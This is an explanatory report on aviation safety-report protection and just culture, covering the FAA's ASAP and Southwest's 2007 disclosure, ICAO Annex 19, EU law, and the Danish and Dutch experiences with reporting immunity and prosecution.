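One decision helped explain the perception. On 16 January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, who was looking for an oil leak died while two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for protection under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and the programme's committee granted it. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the same airline. The FAA sent the pilots warning letters, and its investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline.

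The Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), because investigators examine them anyway and protecting the reports yields little new information. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid in an ASAP report, which they had to file within 24 hours, than in an interview with a federal investigator. The FAA's 2020 circular still does not list accidents among the exclusions.

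### Southwest Airlines and the disclosure of March 2007

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that 46 of its aircraft had missed these inspections, and the next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who oversaw the airline's maintenance.

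The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. He instead encouraged the airline to make a formal voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty, and the FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest stated that it was now complying, but the aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after the first notice, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several of the planes passed through airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

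These details come from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), which also describes how the local FAA office had let this happen. The same inspector could accept and close a disclosure without a manager having to review it. The Southwest employee who ran its disclosure programme had worked for that inspector at the FAA until two weeks before joining the airline. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such safety orders since 1999. Since 2003, the FAA had also officially defined its "customers" as the companies it regulated.

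Two FAA inspectors objected. After one of them raised his concerns, someone complained about him anonymously, and the FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated. Nobody substantiated the complaint. The FAA's internal reviews had established by April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, but he only moved to another office, and the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

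The affair became public in March 2008. The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, and James Oberstar, chairman of the House transportation committee, accused the agency of a "cozy relationship" with airlines, AIN (2008) reported. Southwest settled for $7.5 million a year later. Within days of Oberstar's accusation, airlines were abruptly grounding aircraft and critics were instead accusing the FAA of being harsh and legalistic, according to members of a government review team writing in AeroSafety World (2008).

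The argument against protecting disclosures rests on the fact that both the airline and its inspector benefited here, although a missed inspection normally puts their interests in conflict. Southwest avoided a fine and kept its aircraft in service, and the inspector got a tidy official record of a violation he had failed to stop. Passengers carried the risk without knowing about it. If the regulator had simply punished the violation, it would have had less information on file, but the 46 aircraft would have been grounded.

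As defenders of the programme can point out, Southwest should never have received protection, because it had not stopped the violation and had made similar disclosures before without a lasting fix. But the inspector responsible for enforcing those conditions ignored them, and whistleblowers had to expose him. Such conditions are weak protection against an inspector who goes along with the airline, unless someone outside their relationship checks how he applies them.

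### Repeats and reforms

Southwest violated four different safety orders eight times between December 2006 and June 2008. The airline's disclosures contained a warning that the FAA missed. A violation that recurs after the airline has promised to fix its cause means that the fix failed, whereas a high total alone would not have been a warning.

The review team that the Transportation Secretary had set up after the scandal drew a similar distinction in September 2008. It strongly endorsed the voluntary programmes because most of the information they produced would not surface otherwise. It also warned that if the FAA seemed willing to accept repeated disclosures of the same problem, airlines would have less reason to comply.

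The FAA agreed to most of the Inspector General's recommendations. An office manager now had to approve both the acceptance and the closure of a disclosure, and a senior airline official had to sign it. The agency also began work on a rule that would bar its former inspectors, for two years, from representing an airline they had overseen. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines, citing the cost and the burden on inspectors' families. Moving a third of the principal inspectors each year would have cost $12 million annually.

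Six years later the managers were signing, but often with little information. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined 110 disclosures in 2014 and found that 77 contained no details of any follow-up by the FAA. Inspectors at eight of the ten offices it visited relied on experience and memory to spot repeats, although many of the offices had high staff turnover. One new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before he realised that the FAA had already accepted nine like them from the same airline.

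Under the 2024 rules, the FAA checks whether a violation has the same root cause as an earlier one, and it can refuse protection to an airline with a history of repeats. This closes the loophole that Southwest used, but it also gives airlines less reason to report that a fix has failed, so the FAA has to rely on its own inspections to find out.

### Whether the reports make flying safer

Single cases suggest that airlines can learn from these programmes. In 2011 an airline disclosed that it had flown an aircraft four times with a battery past its shelf life. It found and corrected the fault in its parts-tracking system that had caused the mistake, and no similar incident had been reported by the time of a 2014 audit. But when another airline's employees filed 310 Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports in one quarter, the FAA's summary recorded three safety improvements and nothing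 about the other reports. Some problems, including deviations from assigned altitudes, appeared in the summaries quarter after quarter.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested more broadly whether US airlines learn from close calls. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. After near misses, airlines improved only if the danger had been obvious. Madsen told The Daily Universe (2016), his university's newspaper, that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that seemingly benign ones might be "slipping through the cracks". The study did not compare airlines with and without ASAP, so it cannot show the programme's effect. But it suggests that collecting more reports of harmless-looking events will not help much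 unless somebody works out which could have ended badly.

Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, argue that the programmes can also show the FAA an airline's safety culture, beyond the violations disclosed. An inspector can see, for instance, whether an airline finds its own mistakes and looks for their causes or just blames a mechanic. The inspector is then judging performance by what the reports contain, so an airline cannot improve the inspector's opinion simply by filing fewer. The benefit Mills and Reiss describe is better knowledge for the regulator, which does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

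These programmes need inspectors with time to read, visit and check. In February 2026 the Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines, which bears on ASAP and the disclosure programme although it assessed neither. Yamat (2026) reported that the auditors found too few staff, high turnover and virtual inspections where inspectors should have gone in person. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* (2026) added that inspectors faced barriers to obtaining safety data. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported that the FAA had still not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 for improving its reviews of airlines' safety management systems and data.

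## ICAO Annex 19 and the legal protection of safety information

When a federal judge upheld the release of Comair's safety reports, an international text on protecting such reports existed only as guidance. Much of it has since become binding through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

### What an Annex binds a state to do

ICAO's members are parties to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. Its Annexes contain detailed rules on subjects from pilots' licences to airports, and Annex 19 covers safety management. Each rule is either a Standard, which sets out what states "shall" do, or a Recommended Practice, which sets out what they "should" do. A state must notify ICAO if it does not comply with a Standard, but it has no duty to notify anyone if it does not follow a Recommended Practice.

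ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter to governments with the latest text attached, describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", because a Standard binds a state except where the state has notified ICAO of a difference. A government can therefore decline to protect safety reports as long as it tells ICAO. ICAO admits that the timeliness of these notices is "not entirely satisfactory", so they are an unreliable guide to which countries protect reports.

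An Annex does not directly give pilots or airlines any rights, so each state has to write the protection into its own laws. ICAO leaves states a good deal of freedom in how they do this.

The rules on protecting safety information began as guidance attached to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. In February 2013 ICAO's Council adopted Annex 19, which brought together safety-management material from several older Annexes. The guidance became an attachment to the new Annex, and States may disregard attachments. In March 2016 the Council adopted Amendment 1, which produced the second edition of Annex 19 and turned the guidance into Appendix 3, giving it the same force as the rules it belongs to. States had until November 2019 to prepare for the change.

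### Whose reports states must protect

Chapter 5 of Annex 19 obliges states to protect voluntary reports, any information derived from them, and the people and organisations that supplied them. Under Appendix 3, states must ensure that nobody uses this material:

- in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational staff or organisations
- for disclosure to the public
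- for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety.

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the agency's guidance on applying the Annex, uses "proceedings" broadly. The term can include any step an authority takes towards a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or reasonable expectations, and it also includes an employer's disciplinary process. A state's protection is therefore incomplete if it stops its regulator from punishing pilots but leaves airlines free to dismiss them. Under a separate rule in Annex 19, an airline's safety policy must state when the airline will not discipline its staff.

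Protecting mandatory reports is only a Recommended Practice. The usual justification is that people need an incentive to volunteer information but not to obey the law. ICAO also gives the opposing argument that a legal duty may not be enough to get events reported, and that a protected reporter may add details he would otherwise leave out. The opposing argument seems stronger for near misses, because a pilot can satisfy a legal duty with two sentences that explain nothing.

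ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* states that Annex 19 does not protect people or organisations merely mentioned in a report, although a state may choose to protect them. Under this reading, if a pilot reports that a controller gave him a dangerous altitude, the pilot is protected as a source of the report but the controller is not. The wording of Appendix 3 is less clear, since it bars proceedings against "employees, operational personnel or organizations" without limiting this to those who reported. A controller who knows how ICAO reads the rule has reason to dislike his colleagues' reports, as the controllers' union in the United States warned in 1979.

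### Three grounds for setting the protection aside

A "competent authority" can lift the protection on any of three grounds:

1. **Serious misconduct.** The facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, as national law defines them, may have caused the event.
2. **Justice.** Releasing the information is necessary for the proper administration of justice, and the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting at home and abroad.
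3. **Wider safety use.** Releasing it is necessary for maintaining or improving safety, for example in training material, and the benefits outweigh the same harm.

The misconduct ground has the lowest threshold. The authority needs only a reasonable basis for thinking that someone was grossly negligent, and Appendix 3 does not require it to weigh the effect on reporting. It often has to read the report to decide whether the report can be used. ICAO expects a court, an administrative body or a prosecutor to make this decision, and a prosecutor who makes it is deciding whether to allow evidence for their own case. A pilot considering whether to report a bad mistake can't be sure that the report will be protected.

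The other two grounds require a balancing test. Suppose passengers sue an airline after an accident and ask for all its safety files, hoping to find evidence of carelessness. ICAO recommends that the court start by presuming that they may not use protected information. They should have to identify exactly what they want and show that it is relevant and that they cannot get it elsewhere. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* adds that if the court can reasonably decide the case without a report, it should give more weight to protecting that report.

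If the information is necessary, the court weighs the benefit of releasing it against the reports that people may stop writing as a result. It should also consider whether the reporter consents. The weighing is difficult because the judge can see the benefit but not the reports that go unwritten. ICAO suggests questions to ask but gives no way to estimate this loss, so the judge has to guess how far one decision will lower the reporting rate in the earlier formula.

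A court that allows access can still limit the harm by holding a closed hearing, restricting who may see the report, or removing names. Removing names does not always conceal identities, because if only one airline in a country flies a certain type of aircraft, the type alone identifies the airline and perhaps the pilot.

The competent authority depends on the request. A government department might decide on a journalist's request, and a court on a litigant's. Inside an airline, the authority might be the safety manager or a panel, similar to the American ASAP committees, drawn from management, staff and sometimes the regulator. ICAO wants states to choose these authorities permanently and in advance, so that people who file safety reports know who will decide.

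### Acting on a report to remove a danger

Preventive, corrective or remedial action requires none of these grounds. ICAO's example is an air traffic controller who reports that he briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and his report is the only evidence that he lost consciousness. His employer may take him off duty while doctors examine him, and may eventually retire him for medical reasons, but he should not lose money or reputation. If the employer simply dismissed him, ICAO thinks it highly unlikely that other controllers would report anything similar.

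Remedial action can even include revoking a pilot's licence or some of an airline's operating privileges. Under the manual, the action must have a "demonstrably preventive, corrective or remedial objective and effect". A state should not use a protected report for purely punitive action unless one of the three grounds above applies.

ICAO concedes that people may regard any action against a licence as punishment, whatever its purpose, much as Delta's pilots regarded check rides. To address this, it suggests that the authority explain its reasons clearly. That may help, but a pilot who reports and loses his licence is still worse off than one who kept quiet, and his colleagues can see this.

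### Whether a state may score airlines on protected reports

Annex 19 has no rule specifically about scoring airlines on how many voluntary near-miss reports they file, so whether a regulator may do this depends on the annex's general terms.

An airline's yearly total of near-miss reports is probably protected, as the reports themselves are. Annex 19 defines "safety information" as safety data processed, organised or analysed to make it useful for managing safety, and a yearly count seems to fit. A state therefore may not fine an airline for its total or suspend its certificate as punishment. Publishing a ranking that names the airlines would count as disclosure to the public, so a competent authority would first have to find that publication was necessary for safety and that its benefit outweighed the loss of future reports. The authority could hardly ignore the chance that the ranking itself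 would reduce reporting.

A regulator may use the reports privately to decide which airlines to inspect. Annex 19 requires states to monitor airlines' safety performance and to focus surveillance where concern is greatest. The manual goes further and describes ranking companies by risk to help allocate inspectors. It suggests building each company's risk profile from such things as its finances, turnover among its key managers, earlier audit results and how promptly it fixed the problems those audits found. Measures drawn from the state's own safety data are just one item on the list. An airline would find it harder to improve most of the other items by discouraging reports, although it might still prefer fewer reports if a high total brought more inspectors.

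Bonuses, contracts and licence renewals are harder to classify. A regulator could argue that scoring serves the permitted purpose because rewarding low totals gives airlines a reason to fly more safely. Annex 19 does not define "maintaining or improving safety", so this argument could succeed. But if the manual's test for corrective action also applied to scores, the regulator would have to show that the score benefited safety as well as being intended to. A falling total would not show this, for the reasons given earlier. A decision not to renew a licence would also probably count as an administrative proceeding.

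Mandatory reports have weaker protection than voluntary ones, because Annex 19 only recommends that states protect them. If a state has not followed that recommendation, Annex 19 does not appear to stop it from scoring airlines on their mandatory reports.

In its manual, ICAO advises against numerical targets for reporting, because a maximum could discourage people from reporting and a minimum could lead them to report trivial matters. It suggests watching the trend instead. Yet it also lists "Increase safety reporting levels" as an example of a safety objective and tells organisations that they need a way to measure progress towards their objectives. A manager could easily turn that objective into a numerical target.

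The manual also recommends using rates, so that a busy month does not look like a dangerous one. In its example, controllers record three altitude errors in July and six in August, when there is twice as much traffic. ICAO writes that the rate has fallen, but it is the same. Dividing by traffic adjusts for how busy a month was, but not for changes in the share of errors that people report. ICAO acknowledges elsewhere that changes in working practices can lead to underreporting, and that changes in legal protection can lead to overreporting.

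An oversight body is in a different position from an airline. States may delegate oversight tasks to another state or a regional body, and the manual also mentions private bodies. The state remains responsible and must supervise those who carry out oversight for it, so it may judge their work. If it did so by counting voluntary reports from the airlines a body oversees, that body would have no protection as a source on ICAO's reading, because it did not write the reports and would at most be mentioned in them. The reports could still be used only for safety purposes, and whether scoring is a safety purpose is unsettled. Even if no airline faced a penalty, each would depend on an overseer that could gain from receiving fewer reports.

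### How the European Union wrote the protection into law

The European Union adopted Regulation 376/2014 in April 2014, almost two years before ICAO's Council turned its guidance into binding rules. ICAO now offers both the regulation and the FAA's Part 193 as examples to other states.

The regulation requires airlines and other organisations, national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency to set up mandatory and voluntary reporting channels. An airline analyses the events its staff report and sends its findings to the authority, which checks whether the airline has dealt with the problem. Information from all member states goes into a shared database, the European Central Repository. According to the regulation's preamble, reporters should hear what happened as a result of their reports, because people report more when they get feedback.

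The EU goes further than ICAO requires by protecting mandatory reports and people mentioned in a report. Under its rules, names should stay out of the databases. The preamble to those rules also suggests separating the department that handles reports from the rest of the company, so that a pilot's manager doesn't learn who wrote a report.

Under the EU rules, employers may not treat staff or contractors worse because of what they report, with two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard with respect to an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. ICAO leaves the definition of gross negligence to national law. The EU's own demanding test gives employees a clearer idea of when they are protected, although people can still disagree about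 what makes a failure "profound". The preamble states that a safety culture should not prevent action needed to maintain safety, so a dispute like the one over Delta's check rides could arise in Europe too.

The EU comes closer than ICAO to addressing scores directly. According to the preamble of the EU law, nobody should use the information that states exchange about events to assign blame or "to establish benchmarks for safety performance". This is strong evidence that the legislators foresaw such scoring and disapproved of it. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create duties by itself. This passage also concerns information exchanged across the EU, so it doesn't clearly cover a national regulator that scores its own airlines from its own files. Other passages give regulators full access to the reports for oversight and allow the publication of safety indicators for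 whole countries. A regulator could therefore argue that comparing airlines privately is ordinary oversight, but it would find a published ranking of named airlines much harder to defend.

The EU's highest court has interpreted the confidentiality rules strictly. In 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Two Dutch media companies, RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws, asked the Dutch government for related information in 2018. The minister refused, citing confidentiality under national and EU law, and the companies argued that this violated the freedom of the press. The Dutch Council of State, which was hearing their appeal, asked the EU court how to interpret the regulation.

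*Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 18 January 2024, states that all information national authorities collect or draw up to improve aviation safety under the regulation is confidential. The authorities may not use or release it for any other purpose. The court accepted that this could restrict freedom of expression and information, but held that the restriction was justified and proportionate. Journalists may still look for the information elsewhere, and authorities or courts may choose to release it if this is compatible with aviation safety.

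The ruling assures people who file safety reports that journalists can't obtain their accounts simply by asking the government. But the same rule that protects a pilot who admits a mistake can also protect a ministry from questions about its own conduct. The Dutch request followed the deaths of 298 people, so the public interest in disclosure was about as strong as it could be. The ban on using reports for purposes other than safety supports the case against using them to reward or punish airlines, but the court was not asked whether scoring airlines could itself serve a safety purpose.

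### What Amendment 2 changes

ICAO's Council adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19 on 23 June 2025. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to a regional meeting in Cairo, confirms that the amendment took effect on 4 November 2025. The amendment has applied since 26 November 2026. The principles of protection and the three grounds for lifting it are essentially unchanged, but the rules in Chapter 5 have moved from section 5.3 to 5.4.

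The larger changes concern what states do with the information. States must now monitor each airline's safety performance under a Standard, whereas reviewing it was previously only a recommendation. They must also analyse the data they collect to support safety performance indicators. Chapter 5 therefore requires the same authorities to base safety measures partly on reports and to prevent those reports from being used for anything except safety. Regulators who follow both rules will have report counts available, and someone will probably propose grading airlines on them.

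Other changes reduce the pressure to set targets. States no longer have to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", which many had struggled to do. They must still have indicators, but may support these with qualitative evidence and need targets only "where appropriate". Another new Standard requires states to set out when airlines may resolve certain safety problems internally. ICAO previously only recommended this, and covered it under enforcement policy, not surveillance as it does now.

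Amendment 2 also tightens the rules on sharing. States must help airlines and others exchange safety information, provided that measures ensure it is used only for safety. ICAO expects states to need two to five years to implement the new rules on indicators and analysis, so many national laws will lag behind the Annex.

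## Denmark and the Netherlands: what protection and prosecution did to reporting

Denmark gave aviation safety reports strong legal protection in August 2001, long before ICAO made such protection binding. The same month, a Dutch court convicted two people who had been working in the control tower during a near collision in which nobody was hurt. Reports from controllers rose steeply in Denmark but fell by half in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch controllers' employer.

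### Denmark's law of 2001

Danish pilots already sent reports to their aviation authority in the 1990s, but the reports had no protection from prosecutors or the press. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to disclose their contents. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that operators complained and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

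In 2000 the chairman of the Danish controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept his members from reporting. A parliamentary committee heard from the industry, and in 2001 Parliament voted unanimously to change the law. The new system started on 15 August.

Denmark's law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report listed events, and anyone who fails to do so can be fined. Officials who disclose a report commit an offence. Nobody may prosecute or discipline people on the basis of reports they file within 72 hours, but this immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

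SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. It explains that when a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps his immunity as long as he reports it too. A controller who stays silent breaks the law and risks losing his immunity if the pilot reports the mistake. This makes the duty to report near misses much easier to enforce, at least where someone else saw the event.

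At Naviair, only the safety investigators can open the locked compartment that holds the reports. They give management a reporter's name only if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or signs that the reporter is no longer competent. Naviair may then retrain the reporter or take them off duty, but never as a punishment.

### What the Danish figures show

Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. These figures come from Naviair's own account in *ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), a study by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. Naviair warned against the often-quoted comparison between 15 and 980, because the law obliged controllers to report many kinds of event they had not had to report before.

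Losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison because controllers had to report them both before and after the change. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an industry and government group, gives figures of about 15 reports in the year before and 40 to 50 in the year after, an increase of about threefold rather than 65-fold.

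Dangerous events are unlikely to have tripled in a year, and controllers had previously been punished for these events, so most of the increase probably came from controllers being more willing to report. If the number of losses of separation and the chance of noticing them stayed the same, controllers had earlier been reporting at most about a third of those they noticed.

The figures can't show which part of the reform caused the change in reporting. The duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity all took effect on the same day. Naviair also briefed every controller, introduced electronic forms, and set up a department that told people who filed reports what it had found. Denmark had no comparison group of controllers who received immunity without the other changes.

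Another problem with the figures for pilots is that some of the increase may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented at a conference, gives an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations, but the earlier disclosures may have lowered the starting point. If these reports had halved by 1998 and stayed there, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of their 1996 level.

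It lasted, however. The authority received 3,617 reports from all groups in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year for the first five and a half years.

More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying. The best evidence of a safety benefit concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The reports showed that the problem mainly involved leisure flyers at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by Danish private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Anyone judging the campaign after its first full year would have called it a failure. The later fall looks real because overall reporting held steady, but private pilots may have become more reluctant to report something the authority was campaigning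 against.

Naviair warned other companies to expect this kind of misreading. It said the safest companies would at first look unsafe because they were willing to collect more reports, and added that "for the time being it takes courage to be safe". The task force behind EUROCONTROL's study noted that badly chosen safety performance indicators might jeopardise the whole effort to build a just culture, and that some states and providers hesitated to share data for fear of unfavourable comparisons.

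### The near collision at Schiphol

On the morning of 10 December 1998, low cloud hid the runways at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from the control tower. The driver of a van escorting a Boeing 747 under tow asked to cross runway 24. The transmission was distorted and he did not say which way he was going. The assistant controller who took the call told the trainee controller in charge of the runway that the tow was crossing towards an area called the S apron, when it was actually coming from there.

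The misunderstanding then persisted despite several chances to correct it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001), which draws on the Dutch safety board's report. The trainee tried to switch off the red lights that hold traffic short of the runway, but he chose the wrong side, and his control panel was still set up for an earlier runway configuration. When the driver said he still had a red light, the trainee suspected the panel was at fault and, with his coach's consent, switched off the lights on both sides.

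He later checked the ground radar and saw a target beside the S apron, where he expected the tow to be after crossing. The lights had automatically turned red again. He also heard the driver tell the assistant that the tow had begun to cross, but mistook this for a report that the runway was clear. The trainee cleared Delta flight 39, a Boeing 767 with 138 people on board, to take off. Its pilots saw the 747 ahead and stopped in time.

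The air traffic control provider, LVNL, and the safety board both investigated. They found ambiguous buttons, an assistant without a ground-radar screen of her own, and a coach who was supervising the whole tower at the same time. LVNL made 23 recommendations, all about equipment, staffing and procedures.

About two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant under a law against providing air traffic control in a way that is or could be dangerous. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), the prosecutor saw it as something of a test case. In August 2001 the judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Both sides appealed. In September 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty. It treated the case as an infringement,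 for which Dutch law presumes blame, so the prosecutor did not have to prove blame.

### How good the Dutch evidence is

LVNL said that the number of incident reports from its controllers had halved. Moxon, writing in Flight International, quoted LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, as saying, "We are still suffering because of it."

This figure is weaker evidence than the Danish ones. The published accounts give a percentage without counts, and they differ about the period. SKYbrary places the fall over the years of the court case. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008) describes a 50% drop in the year after a prosecution over a runway incursion at an unnamed provider, probably LVNL. These accounts most likely repeat one figure, which came from an employer with reason to dislike the prosecution.

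The fall in reports may have had causes other than fear. LVNL's recommendations may have prevented some incidents, and air traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001. Controllers may also have withheld reports in protest, which would still be an effect of the prosecution. A EUROCONTROL official told Flight International that no similar fall had appeared across Europe, which counts against a general cause such as less traffic. But EUROCONTROL's central reporting system was new and might have missed such a fall.

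In interviews, some European controllers admitted to EUROCONTROL that they reported an incident only when somebody else, such as the pilot, might report it too. If that is common, the missing reports are those that only the controller could have made. For his master's thesis, *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (2009), Houtman drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires with people in Dutch aviation, the courts and related fields. Houtman, a former aviation policeman who had moved to LVNL, concluded that tougher use of the criminal law had made people in some areas less willing to report.

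One of his interviewees, a young pilot, was appalled to learn that she could be arrested for honestly describing an accident to the police. The law had not changed, but she hadn't known about it. A prosecution may similarly reduce reporting by making people aware of a risk they already faced.

The evidence from Denmark in 1997, Denmark in 2001 and the Netherlands after the prosecution consists of before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The three cases are more convincing together than separately, because reporting fell twice when protection weakened and rose once when it strengthened. We can still only guess how much any one measure contributed.

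The Dutch later developed an arrangement in which a judge, advised by an industry panel, would decide whether a prosecutor could go ahead with a case. In 2024 Dutch prosecutors opened a centre for aviation cases, and those involved hoped it would not lead to weekly court hearings, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024).

### Just culture according to Reason and Marx

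Denmark withholds immunity for gross negligence, while the Dutch court convicted people of something much less serious. Just culture is an attempt to draw the line between the two. The British psychologist James Reason described it in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to give safety information, and even rewarded for it, but also know which behaviour is unacceptable.

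Reason argued against both punishing every error and adopting a "no-blame" culture. Punishing every error brings little benefit, because even the best people make slips. A no-blame culture ignores people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks, and it offers no way to distinguish them from others. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, he wrote that aviation organisations which had tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. Most people should therefore be able to report safely.

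His decision tree asks five questions about each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Was he under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did he knowingly break a safe operating procedure, and was that procedure workable?
4. Could another person with the same motivation, competence and qualifications have made the same error in the same circumstances?
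5. Does he have a history of unsafe acts? If so, he may need training or counselling, though he isn't necessarily to blame.

The fourth question is the substitution test. Someone who fails it may still not be negligent, because the next question in the tree is whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer whose work is influential in hospitals, sorts behaviour by the person's attitude to risk. In 2001 he used four categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. His later, better-known version has three. Human error is an inadvertent slip, and the manager should console the person and fix whatever made the slip likely. At-risk behaviour is taking a risk that the person does not see or wrongly believes is justified, and it calls for coaching. An example is a nurse skipping a barcode check that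 always seems to pass. Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it deserves punishment. The outcome does not affect the response, so a nurse who skips the check gets the same coaching whether or not the patient is harmed.

### The substitution test applied to the trainee

The trainee at Schiphol meant to clear the jet for take-off but not to endanger it, and neither investigation listed alcohol or drugs among the causes. The third question is harder to answer. The safety board's list of causes included a take-off clearance given without positive confirmation that the runway was empty. But the trainee had turned to the assistant for confirmation, saw that her back was turned, and believed he had just overheard the answer. That looks more like a mistaken belief than a deliberate violation.

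The substitution test is whether another trainee in his seat, knowing only what he knew, might have made the same error. She has heard that the tow is heading for the S apron, and the radar shows something beside that apron. The lights are red again, the driver has just spoken to the assistant, and the gap for take-off is about to close. If she might well have cleared the jet too, he passes the test and his error was blameless. If she would have waited for a spoken answer, he fails, but inexperience and an overstretched coach would probably explain why, and the error would then count as system-induced under Reason's tree. The court convicted him even though neither result amounts to negligence under that tree.

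The test's reliability depends on who answers it. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, warns about hindsight bias. People who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. He suggests in *Drawing the Line*, a paper annexed to Dutch parliamentary documents, that the substitute be given all the information up to the crucial moment and nothing after it. So colleagues who have already heard about the 747 on the runway can't take the test properly.

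### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has taught at Lund University in Sweden, argues that this search for better definitions misses the central problem, which is who has the authority to decide whether an act was negligent. Negligence is a judgement about an act, and two people can examine the same act and disagree. For example, EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006) protects actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but someone must still decide which actions meet that standard.

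The Schiphol case supports his view. Investigators attributed that morning's events to badly designed work, while the judges found guilt. EUROCONTROL's 2008 guidance takes a similar position. It warns that a manager or prosecutor with enough authority can see almost any mistake as negligence, and it advises states to settle who makes that judgment before an incident happens.

One reply is that definitions are still useful. If Reason's 10% is roughly right, most cases are easy and the dispute over authority concerns only the few in between. Hudson proposes a joint body of prosecutors and aviation experts that would list unacceptable behaviours in advance and revise the list as reports came in. People could then know before acting that something was forbidden, whatever the outcome. This answers part of Dekker's objection, but somebody must still decide whether a particular act belongs on the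 list.

Experts who are given the decision understand the work better than a judge does, but EUROCONTROL concedes that no research shows they are free of hindsight bias. They may also be too close to the people they judge. This may have been true of the committee in the El Paso case, whose FAA member had once flown for the airline concerned.

### What victims are owed

Another objection is that under just culture, employers, staff and regulators settle matters among themselves and leave out the people who were hurt. Hudson favours wide immunity but accepts that a prosecutor also represents people who have suffered and makes public what happened and why. Denmark's confidentiality rules could stop a bereaved family from learning that controllers had been reporting the same hazard for months.

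It is disputed whether punishment also makes people more careful. The American Law Institute argues, in the commentary on its model criminal code, that the prospect of conviction gives people an additional motive to take care. Hudson replies that there is no evidence of this among aviation professionals, who already hold themselves to high standards. He adds that the threat may draw their attention to whatever seems most likely to get them prosecuted. If he is right, the main remaining purpose of punishment is retribution.

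The conflict between accountability and reporting may be smaller than it seems. EUROCONTROL reports evidence, without giving figures, that prosecutions after accidents do not make staff less willing to report incidents, even in the same organisation. If so, a state could hold people to account after a fatal crash and still protect reports of near misses, which by definition have no injured victims. EUROCONTROL also thinks victims want above all to be heard, and may turn to the courts or the press when a company doesn't respond quickly. They could be heard without a trial, though families may reasonably doubt a process run by the organisation that harmed them.

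### Whether just-culture programmes change what staff do

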